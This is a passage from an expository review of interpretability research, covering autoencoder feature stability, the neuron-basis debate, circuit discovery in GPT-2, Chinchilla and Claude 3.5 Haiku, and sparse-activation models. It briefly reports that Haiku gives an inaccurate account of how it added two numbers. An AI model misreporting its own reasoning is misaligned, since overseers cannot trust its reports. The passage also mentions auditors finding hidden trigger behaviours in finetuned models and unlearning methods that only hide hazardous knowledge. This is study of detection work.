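Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether the features active on a text stay active when the text is paraphrased. They used TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and varied the dictionary size and *k*, the number of features that can be active at once. Common features nearly always stayed active. For rare features, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, the chance of staying active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as *k* rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made little difference.

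This happens because, with a larger *k*, the features just above and just below the cutoff have very similar scores, so a small change in wording can swap them. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time. Reconstruction error fell as *k* rose, so someone who judged these autoencoders by their accuracy would have chosen the ones with the least dependable rare features.

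Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be harmless, since a feature that represents a particular word should disappear when a paraphrase removes that word. As a partial remedy, they trained the autoencoder to keep the original features ranked above their closest rivals, which raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.83 percentage points with little loss of accuracy.

A more basic worry is that a convincing feature may not reveal anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can similarly produce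 plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. A random network has learned nothing, but the text it receives already has structure, and some of that structure may remain in the network's activations. A list of sensible-looking features is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned unless it is compared with a list from an untrained network.

Méloux's team say that probes and even some causal methods have the same problem as autoencoders, and there is no obvious reason why neuron labelling would avoid it.

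### The return to neurons

Neurons have a clear advantage over dictionary features because they are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

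The idea reached a much wider audience in October through Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that he and his co-authors misread their best examples.

One of these was the car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Olah and colleagues had thought the network was storing the car out of the way, for later neurons to recover. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If he is right, they aren't storing the car. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

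The other example was the neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he now explains this by a V shape that both have in common. If he is right, the neuron detects one thing, and the people who labelled it supplied the two meanings. This explanation could be tested in the same way that Olah's team tested curve detectors, for example by showing the neuron plain V shapes. Such a test would be useful because it is easy to find a resemblance between two things after the fact.

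Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After he added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

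This last result is his best evidence against superposition in vision models, because the two accounts predict different things. If a network overlaps rare features to save space, it should overlap more of them when it has less space, and its neurons should become harder to interpret. The evidence depends on judging "many kinds of car" to be one concept, but few people would dispute that judgement.

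The redesigned networks can't show what happened in the original, which still produces messy layers when he retrains it. He followed the original's least legible neurons through training and found that they came to detect things related to what they already detected. He calls this *recursive generalization*. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

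Older evidence suggests the opposite. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and that people found easier to understand. This result does not refute Cammarata's argument, because AlexNet, like the first InceptionV1, predates the architectural changes he credits. But it does show that neurons are not always legible.

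### What counts as one job?

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Many recent models have neurons with two poles because they multiply two sums together:

activation = SiLU(first sum) × second sum

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It acts as a gate, keeping the neuron's activation near zero when the first sum is well below zero. When the gate is open, the second sum can make the activation positive or negative, so the neuron either adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. The neuron's two poles are its strongly positive and strongly negative activations, which can occur on quite different texts.

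The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be for an auditor to count it. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories of other voyages, to steam engines and to other technology of the period. The neuron has one function if only strong activations count, but several if weaker ones do, and the auditor must then decide whether steam engines are related to the Titanic. Cammarata acknowledges this in a footnote, where he also mentions a tool that reported unrelated functions for this neuron. The tool examined only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

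He included a single score because early readers felt lost without one, but he does not think much depends on it. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. This is an easier standard to meet than having "one main job", because an ingenious auditor can connect nearly any two topics. The figure would mean more alongside a control, such as how often the same auditor finds a connection between texts from two randomly chosen neurons.

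The press was less careful with these distinctions. The headline of DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) stated that the functions of 90% of neurons can be explained. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* announced that AI is not a black box and 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In Cammarata's essay, the figure of 99% to 100% applies to the last layer of a retrained image network.

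Researchers were divided. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. "Hunch" is a harsh description of the evidence for language models in October, but it is close to Cammarata's own label, "a working hypothesis". Potts also has a low opinion of sparse autoencoders, so he wasn't defending them as the alternative.

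### Testing the claim on a language model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, was published on 10 November and provides some of the missing measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, which gives 4,096 active neurons per layer. One further expert handles every token.

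They first tested how many of those neurons matter on any given token. In each layer, they kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. Weak activations make neurons appear to have many meanings, so if the model can mostly do without them, researchers have some justification for ignoring them too.

A 2.9% rise in loss is smaller than the damage from the GPT-4 dictionary, but it isn't trivial. It would raise a loss of 2.0 to about 2.06. On the Chinchilla scaling curve, which Bushnaq used for his estimates, that corresponds to losing roughly two-thirds of the training compute. This estimate is crude because the curve describes other models. The comparison with the dictionary still favours the neurons, because Tigges's team ablated them in every layer at once, while Gao's team replaced the activations at only one place.

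The team then traced which earlier parts drive each neuron when it is strongly active and which later parts use its output, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This is a better way to count a neuron's jobs than looking for a theme in a list of texts, because two passages that look unrelated may drive the neuron through the same connections. Someone still has to judge how similar two cases must be to count as one mode. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

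Finally, they had AI agents investigate neurons and write a description of each, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A judge model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that was recoverable.
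- An agent wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks. Random text is rarely about Colorado, so a passage about Colorado is easy to pick out from random passages. It would be harder to tell from a passage about Utah. Also, when a neuron rarely fires strongly, most of the passages the judge flags can be false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages where it fires strongly and on those where it doesn't. In a thousand passages, the judge will probably flag the right one, along with about 50 others.

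Writing new text that activates a neuron more strongly than any in the sample is a tougher test, because a description that fit the sample only by chance would be a poor guide to writing it. But this tests the extreme end of the neuron's range, where the descriptions work best. The 73% figure comes closest to measuring whether a description captures what the neuron does for the model, though it also covers only strong activations, and over a quarter of the recoverable damage remains.

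All of these results come from one model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number* of them. Among the families of ordinary models without experts, the numbers were:

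| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The model that Tigges's team chose was therefore a favourable case, since it needed only 7.8%. Part of the difference arises because the team left the expert that handles every token untouched and did not count its neurons. With those neurons included, inneratom-ai calculates that the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although a better way of ranking them lowers this to 12%.

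The router may also make the neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the neurons inside have nothing else to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. Inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may not hold there.

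For the largest Gemma 3 model, a nearly complete account of a single next-token prediction would involve 286,000 neurons, so in practice even a "sparse" account can be very large. These results do not show that the neurons are hard to label, which is what Cammarata's 90% is about. Inneratom-ai plans to study that separately.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Most work on neurons starts from the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead examined which words a neuron's fixed output vector makes the model more likely to produce. They used the *J-lens*, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Their paper was written in Anthropic's fellows programme and published on 23 November.

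One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged only by its inputs, it would be a textbook polysemantic neuron. An automated description based on the texts that activate it did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a stored fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so facts can be spread out and still be readable.

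The 1% figure measures something narrower than the 90% figure. A neuron passes if it contributes one concept at a time, even in very different contexts. Whether the "John" neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends on the purpose. It has a single job in predicting the next word, but it is useless on its own to an auditor who wants to detect conversations about password cracking, because it also activates in discussions of the Bible.

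In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks, much as DeepMind's team had done with autoencoder features. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similar classifiers had also outperformed the autoencoder features. Unlike classifiers and autoencoders, neurons need no extra training, and a researcher can pick them from their descriptions alone. Adding a neuron's output vector also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

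Comparing a model with a *finetuned* version, meaning one given further training, had some success. Changes in individual neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden, such as a response to a secret trigger. The neuron changes also suggested that most of the tested methods for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge hide it instead of removing it.

All of this work uses models whose weights anyone can download. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says it is reasonable to expect at least some of the methods to transfer to the leading laboratories' own models, but notes that outsiders cannot check this when the architecture is secret.

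### Both kinds of part may be real

Even if neurons are legible, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include the amount of interference that superposition everywhere would cause and the much greater need for compression in the residual stream.

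The arithmetic for Qwen3-32B supports her second reason. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.6 million neurons, and they all write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. At most 5,120 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space. Even if most neurons each have a single, distinct function, their output vectors must overlap heavily.

A sensible division would use neurons to describe what the MLP layers compute, and learned directions to describe what the residual stream holds at a given point in the text. The dictionaries of 2024 were built to read residual stream activations. Neuron labels also don't describe the attention heads. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

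### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

The most severe objection to the essay came from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do. According to the same second-hand account, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. If his number and Cammarata's are treated as measurements of the same thing, they differ by a factor of 9,000.

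Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles with a main theme that a person can recognise, while Hilton's 0.01% is about the workings of the whole model. *Media Monitor* gives no calculation behind the 0.01%, which is best read as an expert's rough estimate. But someone could plausibly accept the 90% and still arrive at a number that small.

Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 weights, which determine when it fires, how strongly, and what it adds to the residual stream. A two-word label such as "the Titanic" may be correct but still not explain how the neuron responds to a different shipwreck, or why it doesn't fire when someone mentions the film. Tigges's team wrote much fuller descriptions, but could still recover only 73% of the damage on the activations they understood best.

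Researchers would also have to work out the connections between neurons. Any neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer, which makes about 1.3 trillion pairs in this model, not counting the attention heads. Most of these influences are surely negligible, but someone has to find out which ones aren't. A team that had labelled every neuron perfectly and worked out 130 million of the connections would have covered 0.01% of them.

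## Can the parts be assembled into an explanation of behaviour?

Researchers may know that one neuron detects Texas and another promotes the names of capital cities without knowing whether the model uses either neuron to answer a question about Dallas, or how the two work together. To explain the answer, they have to find a circuit and show that the model relies on it to produce that answer.

### How GPT-2 Small picks a name

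In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed attempt at the time to find such a circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its main groups follow the steps of this rule. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to make the *name-mover heads* attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

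Two induction heads help locate the first "John". Induction heads normally continue a repeated sequence, so someone who knew only their usual function would have misunderstood their role here.

Wang's team traced the circuit backwards from the logits using *path patching*, which can test a single connection because it changes only what a head passes to one chosen later part of the model. Ordinary patching changes what the head passes to every later part.

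They then tested the whole circuit by replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average. The logit for the right name still exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. The paper calls this test *faithfulness*, but it compares only outputs, so it cannot show that the circuit explains how the model reaches them. They also showed that each of the circuit's 26 heads made some difference once they had removed a suitable set of other heads.

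Their hardest test was for *completeness*. If a circuit includes everything the model uses for a task, removing some of its heads from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing equally well. This held when the team removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for combinations that would produce a gap, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's entire score. One likely reason is redundancy, since ablating all the name movers together reduced the score by only 5% because other heads compensated.

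The 26 heads also depend on MLP layers, which the team left running and did not explain. The model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by rejecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make errors more likely. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit.

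### The same methods on 70 billion weights

GPT-2 Small was already much smaller than the largest models when that study appeared. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter.

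Researchers could not have studied this ability in a much smaller model. A seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, close to guessing, when it had to give the letter of the answer, but 32% when the team scored it on the text of the answers. The large version scored 68% on letters.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. On six topics that the model handles well, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the correct letter. When the team patched these 45 parts from one question into another, the model mostly gave the correct letter for the first question.

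In the team's account, some heads move information from the text of the correct answer to the last position. *Correct-letter heads* use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output. These heads attended to the letters themselves, although the team had expected the model to carry each letter forward to the answer it labels and read it from there.

Lieberum and colleagues also studied what information the correct-letter heads use to find the letter. Three dimensions were enough to preserve the heads' performance on ordinary questions. In this space, the four letters formed one cluster each, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The team guessed that the clusters meant "first item in the list", "second item" and so on.

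If the correct-letter heads respond only to an option's position in the list, the same three dimensions should work when the labels are random letters, such as O, E, B and P. With those labels, the dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore respond partly to position, such as "second item", and partly, it seems, to something specific to A, B, C and D.

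The methods ran on Chinchilla without difficulty, but the explanation covers mainly the last steps of the task. It does not include how the model identifies the right answer, and it only partly predicts what happens when the labels change.

### Too many connections to test one by one

Both teams did much of this work by hand. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a procedure that repeatedly prunes connections from the network. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that the amount of computation required is a problem, because such methods need a separate intervention for every possible connection.

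GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers, and Chinchilla has almost 13 million. At one second per test, checking all of Chinchilla's head pairs on a single pair of prompts would take about 150 days, not counting the MLP layers or the different positions in the text.

Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut for testing many parts at once, also works for connections between parts. It estimates a connection's effect by multiplying the change in the earlier part's output between two prompts by the sensitivity of the final answer to the later part's input. Each extra connection therefore requires only one more multiplication.

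A more careful version, *integrated gradients*, measures the sensitivity at several points between one prompt's activations and the other's, and averages the results. It needs more backward passes, but the number of passes still doesn't grow with the number of connections.

### Circuit tracing

Heads and layers are large units that each do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that connects individual features instead.

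To trace paths through the non-linear MLP layers, the team trained a *transcoder*, a second network that approximates an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large learned list. In their *cross-layer* version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step chain consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version put all of these features in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but it may hide a step-by-step process that the original model uses.

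Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team had excluded prompts the original model got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, where it was more than 80% confident.

A replacement that fails half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder missed, and fix the attention proportions at the original model's values. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but because the correction forces this match, the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

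The researchers can now draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how the tokens in the prompt, the active features and the error nodes lead to the output. With attention fixed and the MLP layers replaced, each connection has a simple strength:

contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

Suppose a "say Austin" feature activates when its total input exceeds 3. A Texas feature with activation 5 and weight 0.4 contributes 2, and a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. Together they contribute 3.5, which activates "say Austin", but neither is enough alone.

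The full graph is too large to read. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 features are active per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features and up to 2.8 million pairs of them. Pruning removes the features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

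### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas.

The graph contained both a route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. In the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups then activated features for saying "Austin".

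To check this, the team intervened in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

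Lindsey's team warn that some of the agreement between graph and model is automatic. Their interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer will respond as the graph predicts whatever the model does. They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence, and the swap produced such a change.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen's team also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the size of the answer, another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when a user asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Its account is therefore a poor guide to what it computed.

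The last-digit route depends on "lookup" features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model needs this intermediate step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two sums both activate the feature, at least one of the other two must activate it as well, even though neither equals 5.

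Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6. The graph correctly showed which features mattered but did not fully predict the effect of suppressing them.

These features resemble the simple rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, and the graph also shows how they connect. Ameisen and colleagues think the features may also be coarse and fine versions of the clock that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, so the two accounts may be compatible.

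Even here, the team mislabelled features when they relied on examples of ordinary text. They thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", and could correct this only because they were able to plot its activation for every possible sum. Researchers can't do this for a feature related to, say, refusing a request, so similar mistakes could easily go unnoticed.

### How often it works, and what the graphs leave out

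Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Follow-up tests can take longer. Each graph normally explains one output token for one prompt. At two hours per token, explaining a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, even if the method succeeded on every token.

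The method leaves a major gap in its explanations because it holds attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Elhage and colleagues' work on induction heads had already explained this step in two-layer models.

The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to the letter B but did not show how the model selected it. By studying whole attention heads, Lieberum's team had partly explained how Chinchilla makes this selection. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 follow-up that explains attention through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

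Error nodes can also prevent researchers from explaining a behaviour. When the team used garbled spelling to ask Haiku for malicious code, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

A graph of active features also leaves out the inactive ones, which sometimes matter most. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen's team found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

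Features can be narrower than their labels suggest. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a circuit that explains "during" in one sentence may not explain it in another.

Ameisen's team also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore useful for suggesting hypotheses, but the longer a chain of steps, the more it needs testing on the original model.

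### Circuits from neurons and from correlations

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced software that makes these graphs for models whose weights anyone can download. Training a cross-layer transcoder still takes a lot of compute, and some methods published in 2026 are meant to avoid that training.

Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The first task they tested was choosing correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The parents…". A circuit of about 200 neurons almost matched the full model on its own, and ablating it removed almost all of the behaviour.

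Much of this success came from tracing the activations of individual neurons. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP layer's output, which combines those activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better gradient method then closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. It needed one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients tested used ten.

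They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. Their method found 257 neurons with a large influence on "Austin". They picked 23 of these whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey's team had found in Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but changing those of the "state" group did not.

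The agreement between two models and two kinds of part is encouraging, but the researchers knew which groups to look for, and their explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Firmer evidence comes from a test on 50 questions of this kind, in which adjusting one neuron that promotes capitals made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

Ameisen's team reported that their transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. Arora and colleagues reply that the team kept only neurons above a fixed activation level in this comparison, and never ran the full tracing method on ordinary neurons. Arora and colleagues' own method also holds attention fixed, so using neurons doesn't solve that problem. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

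Yin and colleagues reduce the computation required by avoiding interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations on many inputs, then fits a form of linear regression to predict each later part from the earlier ones. The regression sets most coefficients to zero, and the method treats the remaining ones as connections.

CircuitLasso was tested on 17 small transformers that other researchers had built with known circuits. The circuits it found differed from the true ones by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 2.98 and 3.61 for two gradient methods. It took 16.3 seconds per case, while the gradient methods took 49.1 and 33.7. This speed advantage is not guaranteed, because the computation CircuitLasso needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it covers.

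The paper reports experiments on models of up to nine billion weights, but the researchers used the largest models for a simpler task. They used the method to rank the features at a single layer by how well they predicted a person's profession, so that they could remove those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B the ranking took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method that uses interventions. The only circuit they traced through several layers of features was in GPT-2 Small.

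That circuit shows the danger of relying on correlations. It linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Yin's team treat this link as spurious. The method takes little compute to find candidate connections, but researchers would still have to test them by intervening.

### Training models with simpler circuits

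Researchers can also train a model to be easier to explain. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI described transformers trained with sparse weights, meaning most are zero. Their circuits have fewer connections, which makes them small enough for people to inspect.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the activations sparse instead. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations can be active at once.

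Most of the model's predictions had small circuits. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. They included neurons for the word "something", for hunger and for verbs. Ablating these 11 neurons left "eat" with 20% of its original probability, so the rest of the model could still partly predict it. In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and one example did not reach 95% even with 50.

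To achieve this, the team used eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. An AI judge found the ordinary model's neurons much harder to interpret, with a score of 0.605 against 0.866 for the team's model, where guessing would score 0.5. According to the team's fitted formula, an MLP layer must be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same accuracy when the number of active neurons falls from 64 to eight. Nobody knows whether this formula holds for models that can do more than write children's stories.

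The model is also useful for checking other methods, because researchers know exactly which neurons produce each output. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one of its layers, with as many features as the layer had neurons and the same number active at once. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of only 1%. But when they matched each real neuron to the most similar transcoder feature, the average cosine similarity between the two output directions was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees.

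A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465, which supports Anthropic's choice of transcoders for circuit tracing. But the result also shows that a transcoder can imitate a layer almost perfectly while using parts noticeably different from the layer's own.

### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

Two theoretical problems would remain even with better features. More than one circuit may reproduce the same behaviour, and no one can test every combination of parts to find what is missing from a circuit.

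Wang and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a model that contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Each circuit alone reproduces the model's answers, so matching those answers can't show which one is the explanation. Similarly, in GPT-2 Small, a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit came within 0.1 of the full model's score. The 26-head circuit was 0.46 away but did better on tests where the team removed random heads or whole groups of heads.

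If the model uses both circuits, an explanation should include both. Lindsey's team found parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated, so using more than one may be normal. The completeness test can detect a missing route, because the full model keeps working when researchers ablate the circuit they know about.

A thorough completeness test has to try every subset of the circuit's parts. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit have about 2 × 10⁷⁷. In the worst case, a backup might switch on only when one particular set of 13 heads is missing. There are 10.4 million ways to choose 13 heads out of 26, and researchers would find the backup only if they happened to ablate the right set.

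A trained network may be much easier to search than this worst case. Wang's team found their largest gaps with a simple procedure that chose heads one at a time, and the fast methods that Yin's team compared came within a few connections of circuits that were already known. Researchers can also look for connections in the weights without trying combinations. These are good reasons to expect a search to find much of a circuit, though not necessarily all of it.

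The Sacramento swap is good evidence that Texas features help produce "Austin", even if the model also has another route to that answer. Showing that it has no other route would take much stronger evidence.

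## How complete does the understanding need to be?

Researchers disagree about whether to try to close the gaps that circuits leave or work with partial explanations. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) describes a debate between *ambitious* and *pragmatic* interpretability. Researchers in the ambitious camp seek a full understanding of a network, built up from its parts. Those in the pragmatic camp start from measurable safety problems and judge progress by improvement on those problems.

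### Proofs that use an explanation

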